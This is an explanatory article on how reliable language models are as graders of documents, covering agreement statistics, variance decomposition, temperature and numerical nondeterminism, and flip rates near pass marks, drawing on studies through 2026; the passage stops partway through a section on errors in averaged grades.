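# How reliable are language models as graders of documents?

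## What a language-model grader is and how its reliability is measured

A language-model grader, also called an "LLM judge" or "autograder" in the literature, is a large language model set up to assess documents. It receives one document or a pair, together with written criteria, and returns a verdict, which can be a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between the two documents. Researchers, educators and companies use such graders on exam essays, research proposals, reports and the output of other language models. The grader includes the model, its instructions, its settings and the rule that turns the model's answer into a grade, because changing any of these can change the result.

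### From document to grade

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for ENEM, the Brazilian university entrance exam, and described the procedure in enough detail to follow a single essay through it.

The description of a grader starts with the exact release of its model. Some of the model names that providers offer are aliases, which the provider can switch to a newer model without notice. A pinned version is a name that always refers to one dated release, which avoids this problem for as long as the provider keeps that release running. Sunkavalli lost access to one of the 12 models partway through the study, when the provider reclassified it as "legacy".

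The model then receives a prompt containing the instructions, the rubric and the essay. The instructions describe the task and the format of the answer. The rubric lists the grading criteria, here the five official ENEM competencies, each worth 0 to 200 points in steps of 40, for a total of up to 1,000. A separate setting, temperature, controls how randomly the model picks each next word (at zero, it always picks the most likely one), and Sunkavalli set it to 0.7. A second setting limited the answer to 100 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

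Many graders write out some reasoning before the verdict. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), for example, instructed GPT-4.1 to give its reasoning and verdict together in JSON, a format that programs can parse. Sunkavalli set a cap that left little room for reasoning and asked only for the scores, also in JSON.

An ordinary program then extracts the verdict, and whoever writes it must decide how to handle invalid output. Some models returned a 100 for a competency, which the ENEM scale does not allow. Sunkavalli's rule moved such values to the nearest allowed score and broke ties downward, so 100, halfway between 80 and 120, became 80. The program may also find no verdict, which is worse. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of graders used to rank AI systems, found that models that reason before answering sometimes returned nothing, because the token limit left room only for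 a score and the reasoning used it up. This removed the grader from the panel without producing an error message.

Finally, the program adds up the scores for the five competencies. Sunkavalli ran every model three times on every essay and averaged the three totals. Other teams average the scores from several models or several wordings of the prompt, or take a majority vote when the grade is a category. Two teams that both report grading "with Claude Sonnet 4.5" may therefore have used quite different graders.

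### Pointwise, pairwise and checklist grading

In pointwise grading, the model scores one document at a time. In pairwise grading, it sees two documents and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between them. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of documents, so comparing every pair among 100 documents takes 4,950 verdicts, while pointwise grading takes 100. But pointwise scores can miss small differences between two documents, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the model changes.

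Anand used 350,000 judgments to measure how much the choice between pointwise and pairwise grading matters when ranking AI systems by the quality of their answers. A coefficient from 0 to 1 measured how dependably the scores separated the systems. With pointwise scores from a single grader, the coefficient had a ceiling of between 0.60 and 0.79, depending on the set of questions, and adding more questions could not raise it. With only the six current models in the panel, the ceilings rose to between 0.80 and 0.93. With pairwise choices, the ceiling was 0.986, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The usual remedy, which Zheng and colleagues already applied, is to run each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same text wins both times.

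A checklist breaks the rubric into statements that the grader marks as true or false. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of grading a customer-service conversation with statements such as "Resolution was clearly explained". The scoring rule may require every statement to pass, or a weighted sum to reach a threshold. Scores can also depend on whether the model marks all the criteria in one answer. Sunkavalli found that the five ENEM scores from a single request were more strongly correlated than differences between the essays would explain, as if one overall impression had influenced all of them. Sending each competency as a separate request roughly halved this effect in the cheaper models.

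Any of these formats can include a reference answer for comparison. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions, each with a pair of answers shown in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 cases. When the prompt also included a reference solution that GPT-4 had worked out separately beforehand, it did so in 3 of 20.

### Why people use graders

A short program can check a text when only one answer is correct, and Anthropic describes such checks as fast, cheap and reproducible. They fail when a correct answer can take many forms, as an essay or a research summary can. Older automatic measures count the words a text shares with a reference text, but this count is a poor guide to the quality of open-ended writing. Human experts can judge such writing, but they are slow and expensive.

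A language model can read free text for close to what it costs to run a program. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models that cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens in April 2026. At those prices, processing a 4,000-token request, enough for a long essay and its rubric, costs between 0.06 and 2 cents, plus a little for the answer. Sunkavalli, working alone, collected 110,571 graded responses.

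The approach got its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and its best-known reliability figure from Zheng and colleagues. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six chatbots and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human verdicts on 85% of pairs, and the humans agreed with one another on 81%. Counting ties, the figures for the first part of each question were 66% and 63%. The result became widely known as "over 80% agreement, the same as between humans". GPT-4 is long obsolete, but the standard design is still to compare a grader's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with one another.

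### Four questions in the word "reliable"

Asking whether a grader is reliable can mean asking any of four questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

Repeatability is how often a grader gives the same verdict when it grades the same document again. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change between two runs. Repeatability is often imperfect even when nothing is altered, partly because the model chooses words with some randomness, which temperature controls.

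Prompt sensitivity is the extent to which grades depend on which of many equally good phrasings of the instructions a team chose. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats each variant of the prompt as a separate, slightly distorted measurement of one underlying quality of the document. If the variants give very different values for that quality, the grades reflect the prompt as well as the document. Sunkavalli tested an independent paraphrase of the rubric in each language. The order of the models from harshest to mildest stayed nearly the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English.

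Validity is whether a grade measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly consistent but always wrong. Norman and colleagues found a similar problem in Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Its verdicts on MT-Bench were almost identical across repeated runs, with a repeatability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but it changed its verdict on 19% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. Its consistent verdicts therefore partly reflected a preference for an answer's position.

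Reproducibility is whether a different team can get the same result using only the published description. A grader may do well on the other three measures and still fail this one if the paper omits the prompt or the provider has withdrawn the model.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) first checked whether each model could return its verdict in a readable format, then whether the verdicts were correct, and then whether they stayed consistent across prompts, dropping the models that failed at each stage. This order makes sense for testing any grader, because all later measurements are meaningless if the verdicts can't be read, and consistency is no use if the verdicts are wrong.

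### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Three of the four questions require comparing two sets of verdicts, from two runs, two prompts, or a grader and an expert. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of documents on which the two verdicts match. It makes graders look more reliable than they are whenever one verdict is much more common than the other.

Suppose two graders each pass 82.5% of documents and agree on 85%. Out of 1,000 documents, both pass 750, both fail 100, and they disagree on the other 150. If each had instead passed 82.5% of the documents at random, without reading them, both would pass a document with probability 0.825 × 0.825, or 0.681, and both would fail it with probability 0.175 × 0.175, or 0.031. They would agree on 71% of documents by chance.

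Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, takes this luck out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, that is (0.850 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711), or about 0.48, so the two graders' agreement is about halfway between what chance would produce and perfect agreement. At least one grader failed 250 of the documents, but both failed only 100 of those. The 85% agreement rate is therefore a misleading measure of how well the grading catches bad documents.

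Kappa also depends on the mix of documents. If each grader had passed half of them, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. Kappas from different collections of documents are therefore hard to compare. For ordered scores, weighted kappa penalises a disagreement of three points more than a disagreement of one. A related coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, works for any number of graders or runs. The 0.992 for Qwen 3 8B is an alpha.

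In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran the largest published comparison of graders, testing 21 models from nine providers on three public collections of paired texts with known preferred answers. The 118 runs produced about 541,000 judgments, all at temperature zero. On MT-Bench, the models agreed with the human verdicts on 79% to 85% of pairs, with kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues write that a grader with 85% agreement has a kappa of about 0.48, the same pair of numbers as in the example.

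Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance can explain only part of it. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (first, second, tie), and they take chance agreement to be about one third. At that level, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, well above the reported 0.48. Ties probably explain the rest, because the 85% excludes every pair that the human called a tie, whereas the kappa seems to include them. With chance at one third, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 on the same questions with ties counted. RewardBench, another of the three collections, supports this explanation. Each of its pairs has one preferred and one rejected text, so its labels contain no ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 95.6% of those labels. With chance agreement at one half, that should give a kappa of 0.91,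 and the reported value is 0.90.

So the warning against quoting raw agreement still applies, and readers also need to know how ties were handled. Models sometimes declare few ties. The GPT-4.1 grader in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* called a tie on only 4.25% of single-question comparisons, and the study links this to the many cases in which the grader reversed the human preference.

The same experiment shows that a model's agreement with humans on one collection is a poor guide to its agreement on another. On JudgeBench, the third collection, one answer in each pair is objectively correct, and the kappas of the 21 models ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. The models scored so similarly on MT-Bench that tiny differences decided their ranks, and its verdicts are about preference rather than correctness. A statement like "this model agrees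 with humans 84% of the time" is therefore incomplete without the documents and the kind of verdict.

### Why expert agreement is the yardstick

An expert label is one person's reading of a document, and a second expert would sometimes have given a different label, so a grader that agrees with an expert on 85% of documents is not necessarily wrong on the other 15%. Suppose each document has a correct pass-or-fail verdict, and two experts each find it 90% of the time, making mistakes independently. They agree with each other on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% of documents. A grader that was always right would agree with each expert on only 90%, and one that agreed with the first expert on 100% would have reproduced all of that expert's mistakes.

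A grader's agreement with experts should therefore be compared with the experts' agreement with each other on the same documents and rubric. Kishore's (2026) tutorial for researchers who use models to rate language learners, *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, repeats a working rule from the older literature on automated essay scoring. Under that rule, the weighted kappa between machine and human should be no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two humans. A grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, as GPT-4 did (85% against 81%), without being a better judge. Individual experts have their own quirks, so a grader that usually sides with the majority will agree with a randomly chosen expert more often than another expert does.

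Measured reliability also depends on whether one compares the order of the documents or their actual scores. Sunkavalli also had 11 of the models grade 1,400 English school essays that two trained people had already scored independently. The best models came close to the human standard in ordering the essays but did worse on the actual scores. Across the four essay sets, their correlations with one human rater ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the other human. In one set, scored on a five-point range, the typical difference (root mean square) between the best model's scores and the human scores was 0.85 points, compared with 0.63 between the two humans. In another set, with a 12-point range, it was 3.54 points, compared with 1.88. The best model beat the human benchmark in one of the four sets.

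The standard against which a grader is measured can itself be poor. Anthropic's guide advises writing tasks so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, because vague criteria add noise to the scores. This is hard to achieve for technical writing, where experts may differ for good reasons.

### The intraclass correlation

Kappa suits verdicts that fall into a few categories. On a scale of 1,000 points two graders will rarely give identical totals, and the interesting question is how large their differences are compared with the differences between documents. The intraclass correlation expresses this as a share of variance. Let D be the variance that comes from real differences between the documents, G the variance that comes from some graders being harsher than others across the board, and E everything left over. For a single score there are two versions:

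consistency = D / (D + E)

absolute agreement = D / (D + G + E)

If one grader gives every document 50 points less than another, consistency is a perfect 1 but absolute agreement is lower. Consistency is enough for ranking documents, but applying a pass mark requires absolute agreement, because a harsh grader will fail documents that a mild one passes.

The difference between the two is large for language models. Of the 12 models Sunkavalli tested on ENEM essays, the harshest scored 189 points below the human reference on average and the mildest 30 points above it, a spread of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Yet all 12 had nearly the same ordinary correlation with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant offset affects neither correlation nor the consistency version. Choosing between the models by correlation would therefore have missed the largest difference among them,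 which was how harshly they scored.

An intraclass correlation is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the "graders" in the formula were different models or repeated runs of one model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) used repeated runs, with two small OpenAI models each scoring the same answers 50 times. The absolute-agreement figure was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini, so measurement error accounted for 42% and 23% of the variation in a single score, respectively. These figures measure repeatability, not whether the two models would agree with each other or with a person.

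### Splitting the variation into its sources

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, extends the same idea to several sources of variation at once. Kishore applies it to language models. A sample of documents goes through several models, each with several wordings of the prompt, and each combination runs more than once. The total variance of the scores then splits into a sum:

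total = D + M + W + DM + DW + MW + DMW + R

D is again the real difference between documents. M is the harshness of the model and W is the effect of the wording, and each shifts the scores of all documents alike. DM is disagreement between models about particular documents, as when one model rates an essay highly and another marks it down. DW is the same kind of disagreement between wordings. MW and DMW are combinations of these effects, as when a certain wording makes one model harsher and leaves another unchanged. R is the variation from run to run when the document, model and wording all stay the same.

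The distinction between M and DM matters in practice because a researcher can allow for a constant offset in a grader's marks once she knows its size, but no single correction removes disagreement about individual documents. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses simulated data to show how she can separate the two by comparing the grader's marks with her own on 100 answers.

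Sunkavalli's ENEM scores provide a real example of the split. All the models received the same instructions, so the terms for wording drop out and the graders differ only in their models.

| Source of variation in one ENEM score | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Differences between essay topics | 3.5% |
| Harshness of the model | 16.7% |
| Models disagreeing about particular essays | 14.3% |
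| Models being harsher on particular topics | 1.0% |
| Change between runs | 7.8% |

These components yield three different reliability figures from the same data. If a team reruns the same grader, the correlation between the two sets of scores should be about 0.91 on average. If it switches to another model from the panel and looks only at how the essays compare with one another, the figure is about 0.72. If it switches models and cares about the actual points, the figure is about 0.60. All three are correctly called "reliability", but the first shows only that the grader gives similar scores when rerun, and readers of a paper that reports it may well take it to mean more.

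The shares depend heavily on the material. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), which covers several tasks and languages, found that the choice of model explained 8.7% of the variance in scores overall and 43.8% in the grading of summaries. The prompting strategy explained 1.2% by itself, and the combination of model and strategy explained 5.6%, so the effect of a strategy depended mostly on the model. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar pattern when three models judged whether 141 chatbot answers were safe. The choice of model contributed 43.8%, disagreement between models over particular answers 16.7%, the combination of wording and model 12.4%, and wording alone less than 0.5%. These percentages are not comparable with Sunkavalli's, because they describe the average score over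 all 141 answers and Sunkavalli's describe single scores. Averaging removes almost all run-to-run noise, which Messing notes was a large component for the individual answers.

Once the components are known, they show what averaging can buy. For a ranking of documents, with scores averaged over m models, w wordings and r runs, the remaining error is

error = DM/m + DW/w + DMW/(m × w) + R/(m × w × r)

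Extra runs shrink only the last term. In Kishore's worked example, which uses simulated scores, a single run of one model with one wording has a reliability of 0.74. Five runs raise it to 0.78. Four runs spread over two models and two wordings raise it to 0.88, at a lower cost. Real components will differ, but those Sunkavalli reports show a similar pattern, with 7.8% of the variance coming from the runs and 32% from the models.

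Whether the model terms count as error depends on the claim being made. A team that will only ever use one panel of models can treat the panel's shared judgment as the thing it measures. In Kishore's example, this raises the reliability of a panel of three models and four wordings from 0.93 to 0.98, but the scores then reflect only those three models' judgment, and another capable model might score the documents differently. A high reliability figure doesn't establish validity in either case. If every model gives longer documents higher scores, the calculation counts that difference under D, as real quality.

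A study can easily fail to measure the run component. With only one run per document, it cannot separate R from the disagreement terms. With several runs, each one must query the model again. Anand sent every request three times and at first found the graders perfectly repeatable, but the service that relayed the requests had been storing answers. For 99.8% of the repeated requests, it had returned a byte-identical stored copy without querying the model again.

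## Why the same grader gives the same document different grades

An unchanged grader's grades vary from run to run for two reasons. Most models choose their words partly at random, and their arithmetic gives slightly different results depending on how busy the server is. The random choice is usually the larger cause, and a team can switch it off on many models. The arithmetic is harder to control because it depends on hardware and software that usually belong to the provider.

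### Random choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, with higher numbers for likelier tokens. The software converts the logits into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. Temperature enters in the conversion. If two tokens have logits a and b, then at temperature T

probability of the first / probability of the second = e^((a − b) / T)

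If two tokens have logits that differ by 1 and all other tokens are ignored, a model at a temperature of 1.0 picks the less likely one 27% of the time. At 0.7, the setting Sunkavalli used for the Brazilian essays, it picks that token 19% of the time, and at 0.1 about once in 22,000 draws. *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) reports that 0.1 and 1.0 are the two most common settings for graders. Two teams that both follow common practice can therefore have very different amounts of randomness in their grades.

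If the grader returns only a score, it draws that score at random from the probabilities it assigns to the possible scores. If it writes out its reasoning first, it also draws each word of the reasoning at random, and each word affects the later ones and the final score.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) measured the effect of temperature on a grader that scored chatbot answers for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The grader scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 points at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The averages of the five scores still ranked the answers about equally well at all three temperatures, and their correlation with the intended level of sycophancy was about 0.88. This was an easy test of ranking, though, because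 the answers came from only three widely separated levels.

Some providers also accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. Cohere, for example, says that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, but warns that updates to the model may invalidate the seed.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the variation

Even at temperature zero, where there is no random draw, the same input often produces different text because the logits vary slightly between runs.

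Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A large language model performs billions of additions for every token.

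In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He explains why the order of additions changes between runs. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. To keep all its processor's cores busy, it divides the work differently for small and large batches. With a small batch, it may split a single long sum among several cores and then combine the partial results, which changes the order. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which users can't see or control.

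Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU) with the batch size fixed, and every result was identical to the last bit. This showed that the variation in grades isn't caused by the chip's cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed.

The company then asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Most of the 80 versions therefore diverged from one another later in the text.

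Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, a common design that gives rounding another way to affect the output. Its layers contain many sub-networks, and a small router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. When two sub-networks are nearly tied, a rounding difference can send the token to a different one, which changes later calculations much more than the original rounding did. But when Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of the additions, the same model produced 1,000 identical texts, so the router does not add randomness of its own.

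Moving a model to different hardware or another number format can also change its output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran TinyLlama, a very small model, at temperature zero in two 16-bit number formats. The model repeated its output exactly within each format, but only 41% of outputs matched between the two. A provider that changes the format or the chips can therefore change some verdicts without changing the model's name.

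### How a rounding difference becomes a different verdict

Rounding can change a word only where the two most likely tokens are almost tied. Suppose a grader, reasoning about a research proposal, has written "With 40 participants, the sample is". The most likely next words are "small", with a logit of 11.40, and "adequate", with 11.38. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 8 and 16 come in steps of 1/16, so both logits round to 11.375. Doing the additions in a different order can push either logit up a step, making its word the most likely.

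If the grader calls the sample "small", it will probably go on to explain what the study cannot detect with so few people, and it may give the proposal a 6. If it writes "adequate" instead, it has no such weakness to discuss and may give a 7, so the rounding can turn a fail into a pass when the pass mark is 7.

Longer reasoning contains more near ties between the two most likely next tokens, which gives two runs more chances to diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Accuracy varied more across these combinations for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, than for other models. Where two runs diverged, the two most likely tokens had swapped ranks, and in the reasoning models the gap between their probabilities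 was often tiny.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that some graders comparing the safety of two chatbot answers changed their votes between runs, even at temperature zero. It argues that this may not be a fault, because the small numerical noise that remains at temperature zero can reverse a vote only if the model rated the two answers about equally safe. This argument works well for a grader that gives its verdict immediately, but less well for one that reasons first, because the noise may have tipped a near tie between two words early in the reasoning, and the final verdict can then look decisive in both runs. The paper recommends averaging repeated runs, which is sensible for both kinds of grader.

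### Calculations that do not depend on batch size

As a remedy, Thinking Machines Lab proposed adding the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, which engineers call batch-invariant calculation. Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that relates each token to the earlier ones) are the three operations in a language model that add up long lists of numbers. For normalisation and matrix multiplication, the software always divides the work in the same way, even when another way would be faster. Attention is more difficult because the list grows with the text, so the software keeps the size of each piece constant instead of the number of pieces. It then always cuts the same text in the same places.

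This makes the model slower. In the company's test on one GPU, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model normally took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with faster attention took 42 seconds, 62% longer than normal. The company had made little effort to optimise the code.

The slowdown can be larger on a shared server. In *LLM-42* (2026), only one of the 11 requests a server was handling needed repeatable output, but the server had to process the whole batch the slower way, and its total speed fell by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests this may be why engineers use repeatable calculation mostly for debugging and verification.

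Later systems have reduced the slowdown. *CoRun* (2026) pads every batch to a fixed shape, so that ordinary fast software performs the additions in the same order each time. On three large models, it processed 15% to 324% more text in the same time than batch-invariant calculation did. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its repeatable system takes about 1.8% longer to answer.

By September 2026, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models, both offered a repeatable mode. *Vosti* (2026) tested the two modes by varying the batch size, how the server split the prompt and whether it reused earlier calculations. Both modes still produced mismatched logits. However, a mismatch changes the text only where two tokens are nearly tied, so these modes may still remove most of the flips.

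A team that runs an open model on its own machines can use such a mode, but a team that rents a model can use one only if the provider offers it. The mode makes grades more consistent but doesn't improve their accuracy.

### Why flips gather near the pass mark

Suppose a grader passes a certain document with probability p each time it runs, and that the runs are independent. Two runs disagree if the first passes the document and the second fails it, or the other way round. Each of these has probability p(1 − p), so

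probability that two runs disagree = 2p(1 − p)

This is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when p is 0.9 and 2% when p is 0.99.

The value of p depends on how far the document's average score lies from the pass mark. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 10. If the scores follow a bell curve with that spread and the pass mark is 7, the formula gives these results:

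| Document's average score | Chance of a pass | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 7.6 | 84% | 27% |
| 8.2 | 98% | 4% |
| 8.8 | 99.9% | 0.3% |

A difference of little more than one point separates a document that is equally likely to pass or fail from one whose verdict is nearly certain. A grader's overall flip rate therefore depends heavily on which documents it grades. Suppose that, of 1,000 documents, 900 are clear passes with a 0.99 probability of passing on each run, and 100 are borderline with a probability of 0.5. About 68 verdicts will change between two runs, 50 of them on borderline documents. The overall flip rate is under 7%, which sounds acceptable, but the rate among borderline documents is 50%. A team that measured only clear cases would find a flip rate of about 2%.

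### A safety test with the temperature left unset

Tamba (2026, *Necessary but Not Sufficient*) found borderline flips of this kind in aisev, open-source code from Japan's AI Safety Institute for testing the safety of language models. In aisev, a language model grades the tested model's answers as pass or fail, and developers may use these grades to decide whether to release a system. The code did not set a temperature or a seed for the grader, and the provider silently applied its default temperature of 1.0. Items near the boundary then passed in some runs and failed in others under identical conditions. Over 20 runs, the disagreement on a single item reached about 50%, as it would with coin tosses.

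Tamba then made 690 calls to graders from two providers, using three tiers of model and five combinations of sampling settings. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips, but 1 or 2 of the 7 borderline items still changed, even when top_k = 1 also restricted the model to the most likely token. Random sampling cannot explain those flips, so the logits must have differed between runs.

Tamba's seven items were borderline, so the result does not give the flip rate of a whole safety test. A few runs can also miss rare flips. A document with p = 0.99 has an 82% chance of passing 20 times in a row and looking stable.

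A temperature set in code may not reach the model. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a fault in the company's library for building AI agents. The library treated a temperature of zero as if the user had set nothing, so requests to Claude ran at the default of about 1.0. Before Agno fixed this in May 2026, a team could have set the temperature to zero and reported that setting in a paper, even though its grading ran at about 1.0.

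Some newer models no longer let users change the temperature. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its successors return an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default. Real Python, a site for programmers, notes that some other current reasoning models also reject non-default temperatures. Anthropic's migration guide says that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models.

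Newer models have other defaults that affect a grader. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, users cannot turn off that model's reasoning, so a grader built on it always reasons before giving a verdict. How much it reasons depends on a setting called effort, which defaults to medium on Opus 5.5 and defaulted to high on Opus 5. A team that upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting effort will therefore change both the model and its effort level.

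### Flip rates in two experiments

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each on the same texts with the same prompts and settings. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B. In one task, the models decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its article. In another, they picked the better of two chatbot answers from MT-Bench, with ties allowed. The study measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, for which 0.8 is a common threshold for good agreement.

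| Model | Consistency of summaries | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled model | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3-32B, the most repeatable of the three models, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench pairs. On each of the other 38.7%, at least two of the three possible comparisons between runs show a disagreement. On average, then, two runs disagreed on at least 25.8% of the MT-Bench pairs (two thirds of 38.7%).

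The runs in *Rating Roulette* used random sampling of words. Norman and colleagues ran the smaller Qwen 3 8B at temperature zero, and its MT-Bench verdicts barely changed between runs. The two studies differ in other ways too, but a gap this large suggests that random sampling caused most of the instability in *Rating Roulette*.

Switching off sampling did not make the verdicts more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared three ways of using each model on the summaries. They measured accuracy against human labels, giving equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries.

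| Model | Single run, average | Majority of three runs | Sampling switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled model | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off sampling makes grading worse, but their evidence is weak because the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the typical variation between single runs. The gain of 1.2 to 2.5 points from a majority vote is more convincing. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada also found that graders matched human preferences better with sampling than without it. Teams therefore have some reason to prefer a vote over several sampled runs to one run at temperature zero, if they can afford the extra runs.

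Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* used fewer texts but many more runs. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which the graders scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. The flip rate, meaning the share of runs that differed from the most common verdict on a pair, averaged 13.6%, but the flips were concentrated in a minority of the pairs. The median was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, while 28% of the pairs had a flip rate above 20%. The highest was 56%, which could exceed 50% only because the graders could also declare a tie.

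"Flip rate" here means the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. The paper interprets the 13.6% average as meaning that about one in seven verdicts would change in a second run, but this understates the chance that two runs disagree. For a pair with a 10% flip rate, two runs disagree 18% of the time. An average flip rate of 13.6% implies that two runs disagree on between 14% and 24% of verdicts, depending on how the flips are spread over the pairs.

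The order of the answers also changed at random between runs, so some of these flips come from a preference for the first or second position. At temperature zero, Yagubyan ran each comparison 10 times and found flip rates of 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical differences on the provider's servers, but position preference could account for many of them if the order also changed in these runs.

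The five models in the two experiments came out between July 2024 and April 2025 and are much less capable than the models available in late 2026, so their flip rates are a poor guide to a current grader's. In *Rating Roulette*, the newest model was the most repeatable on both tasks, so current models may well grade the same texts more consistently. But a more capable grader will still have some documents close to its pass mark.

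*The Coin Flip Judge?* also estimated how many runs a majority vote needs. It took the most common verdict over all 50 runs as the reference and checked how often the majority verdict in random samples of those runs matched it. A single run matched the reference 86.6% of the time. Three runs raised this to about 90%, and 11 runs to 95%. For the 14 pairs with flip rates below 10%, three runs were enough to reach 95%. The other 15 pairs needed 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 runs were too few to reach 95%.

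## Stable averages and unstable individual verdicts

A grader can change its verdict on a fifth of the documents between two runs and still produce almost the same average, because random changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a grader passes or fails 1,000 documents and 200 verdicts change on the second run. If each change is equally likely to go either way, about 100 documents move from pass to fail and about 100 from fail to pass. The difference between those two numbers is typically about the square root of the number of changes, which is 14 here, so the pass rate moves by about 1.4 percentage points.

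Flips cancel more fully across more documents, which makes the pass rate more stable but not the verdict on any single document. At the same flip rate, the pass rate typically moves by 4.5 points for 100 documents and by 0.45 points for 10,000.

### Three parts of the error in an average

Flips are only one source of error in an average grade. Suppose a team grades a sample of n documents, r times each, to estimate the average quality of all documents of that kind. The error then has three parts:

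mean squared error = B² + D/n + R/(n × r)

B is the grader's bias, the error that would remain after unlimited runs on unlimited documents. As in the earlier formulas, D is the variance between documents and R is the variance from run to run. Here D adds to the error, because another sample might have contained better or worse documents. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates D from R in the same way for the benchmark scores of AI models.

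For example, a grader might pass 60% of documents, three percentage points too many, and give different verdicts on 20% of all documents between two runs. R is half the disagreement rate, or 0.10. The total variance of a pass-or-fail verdict at a 60% pass rate is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, which leaves 0.14 for D.

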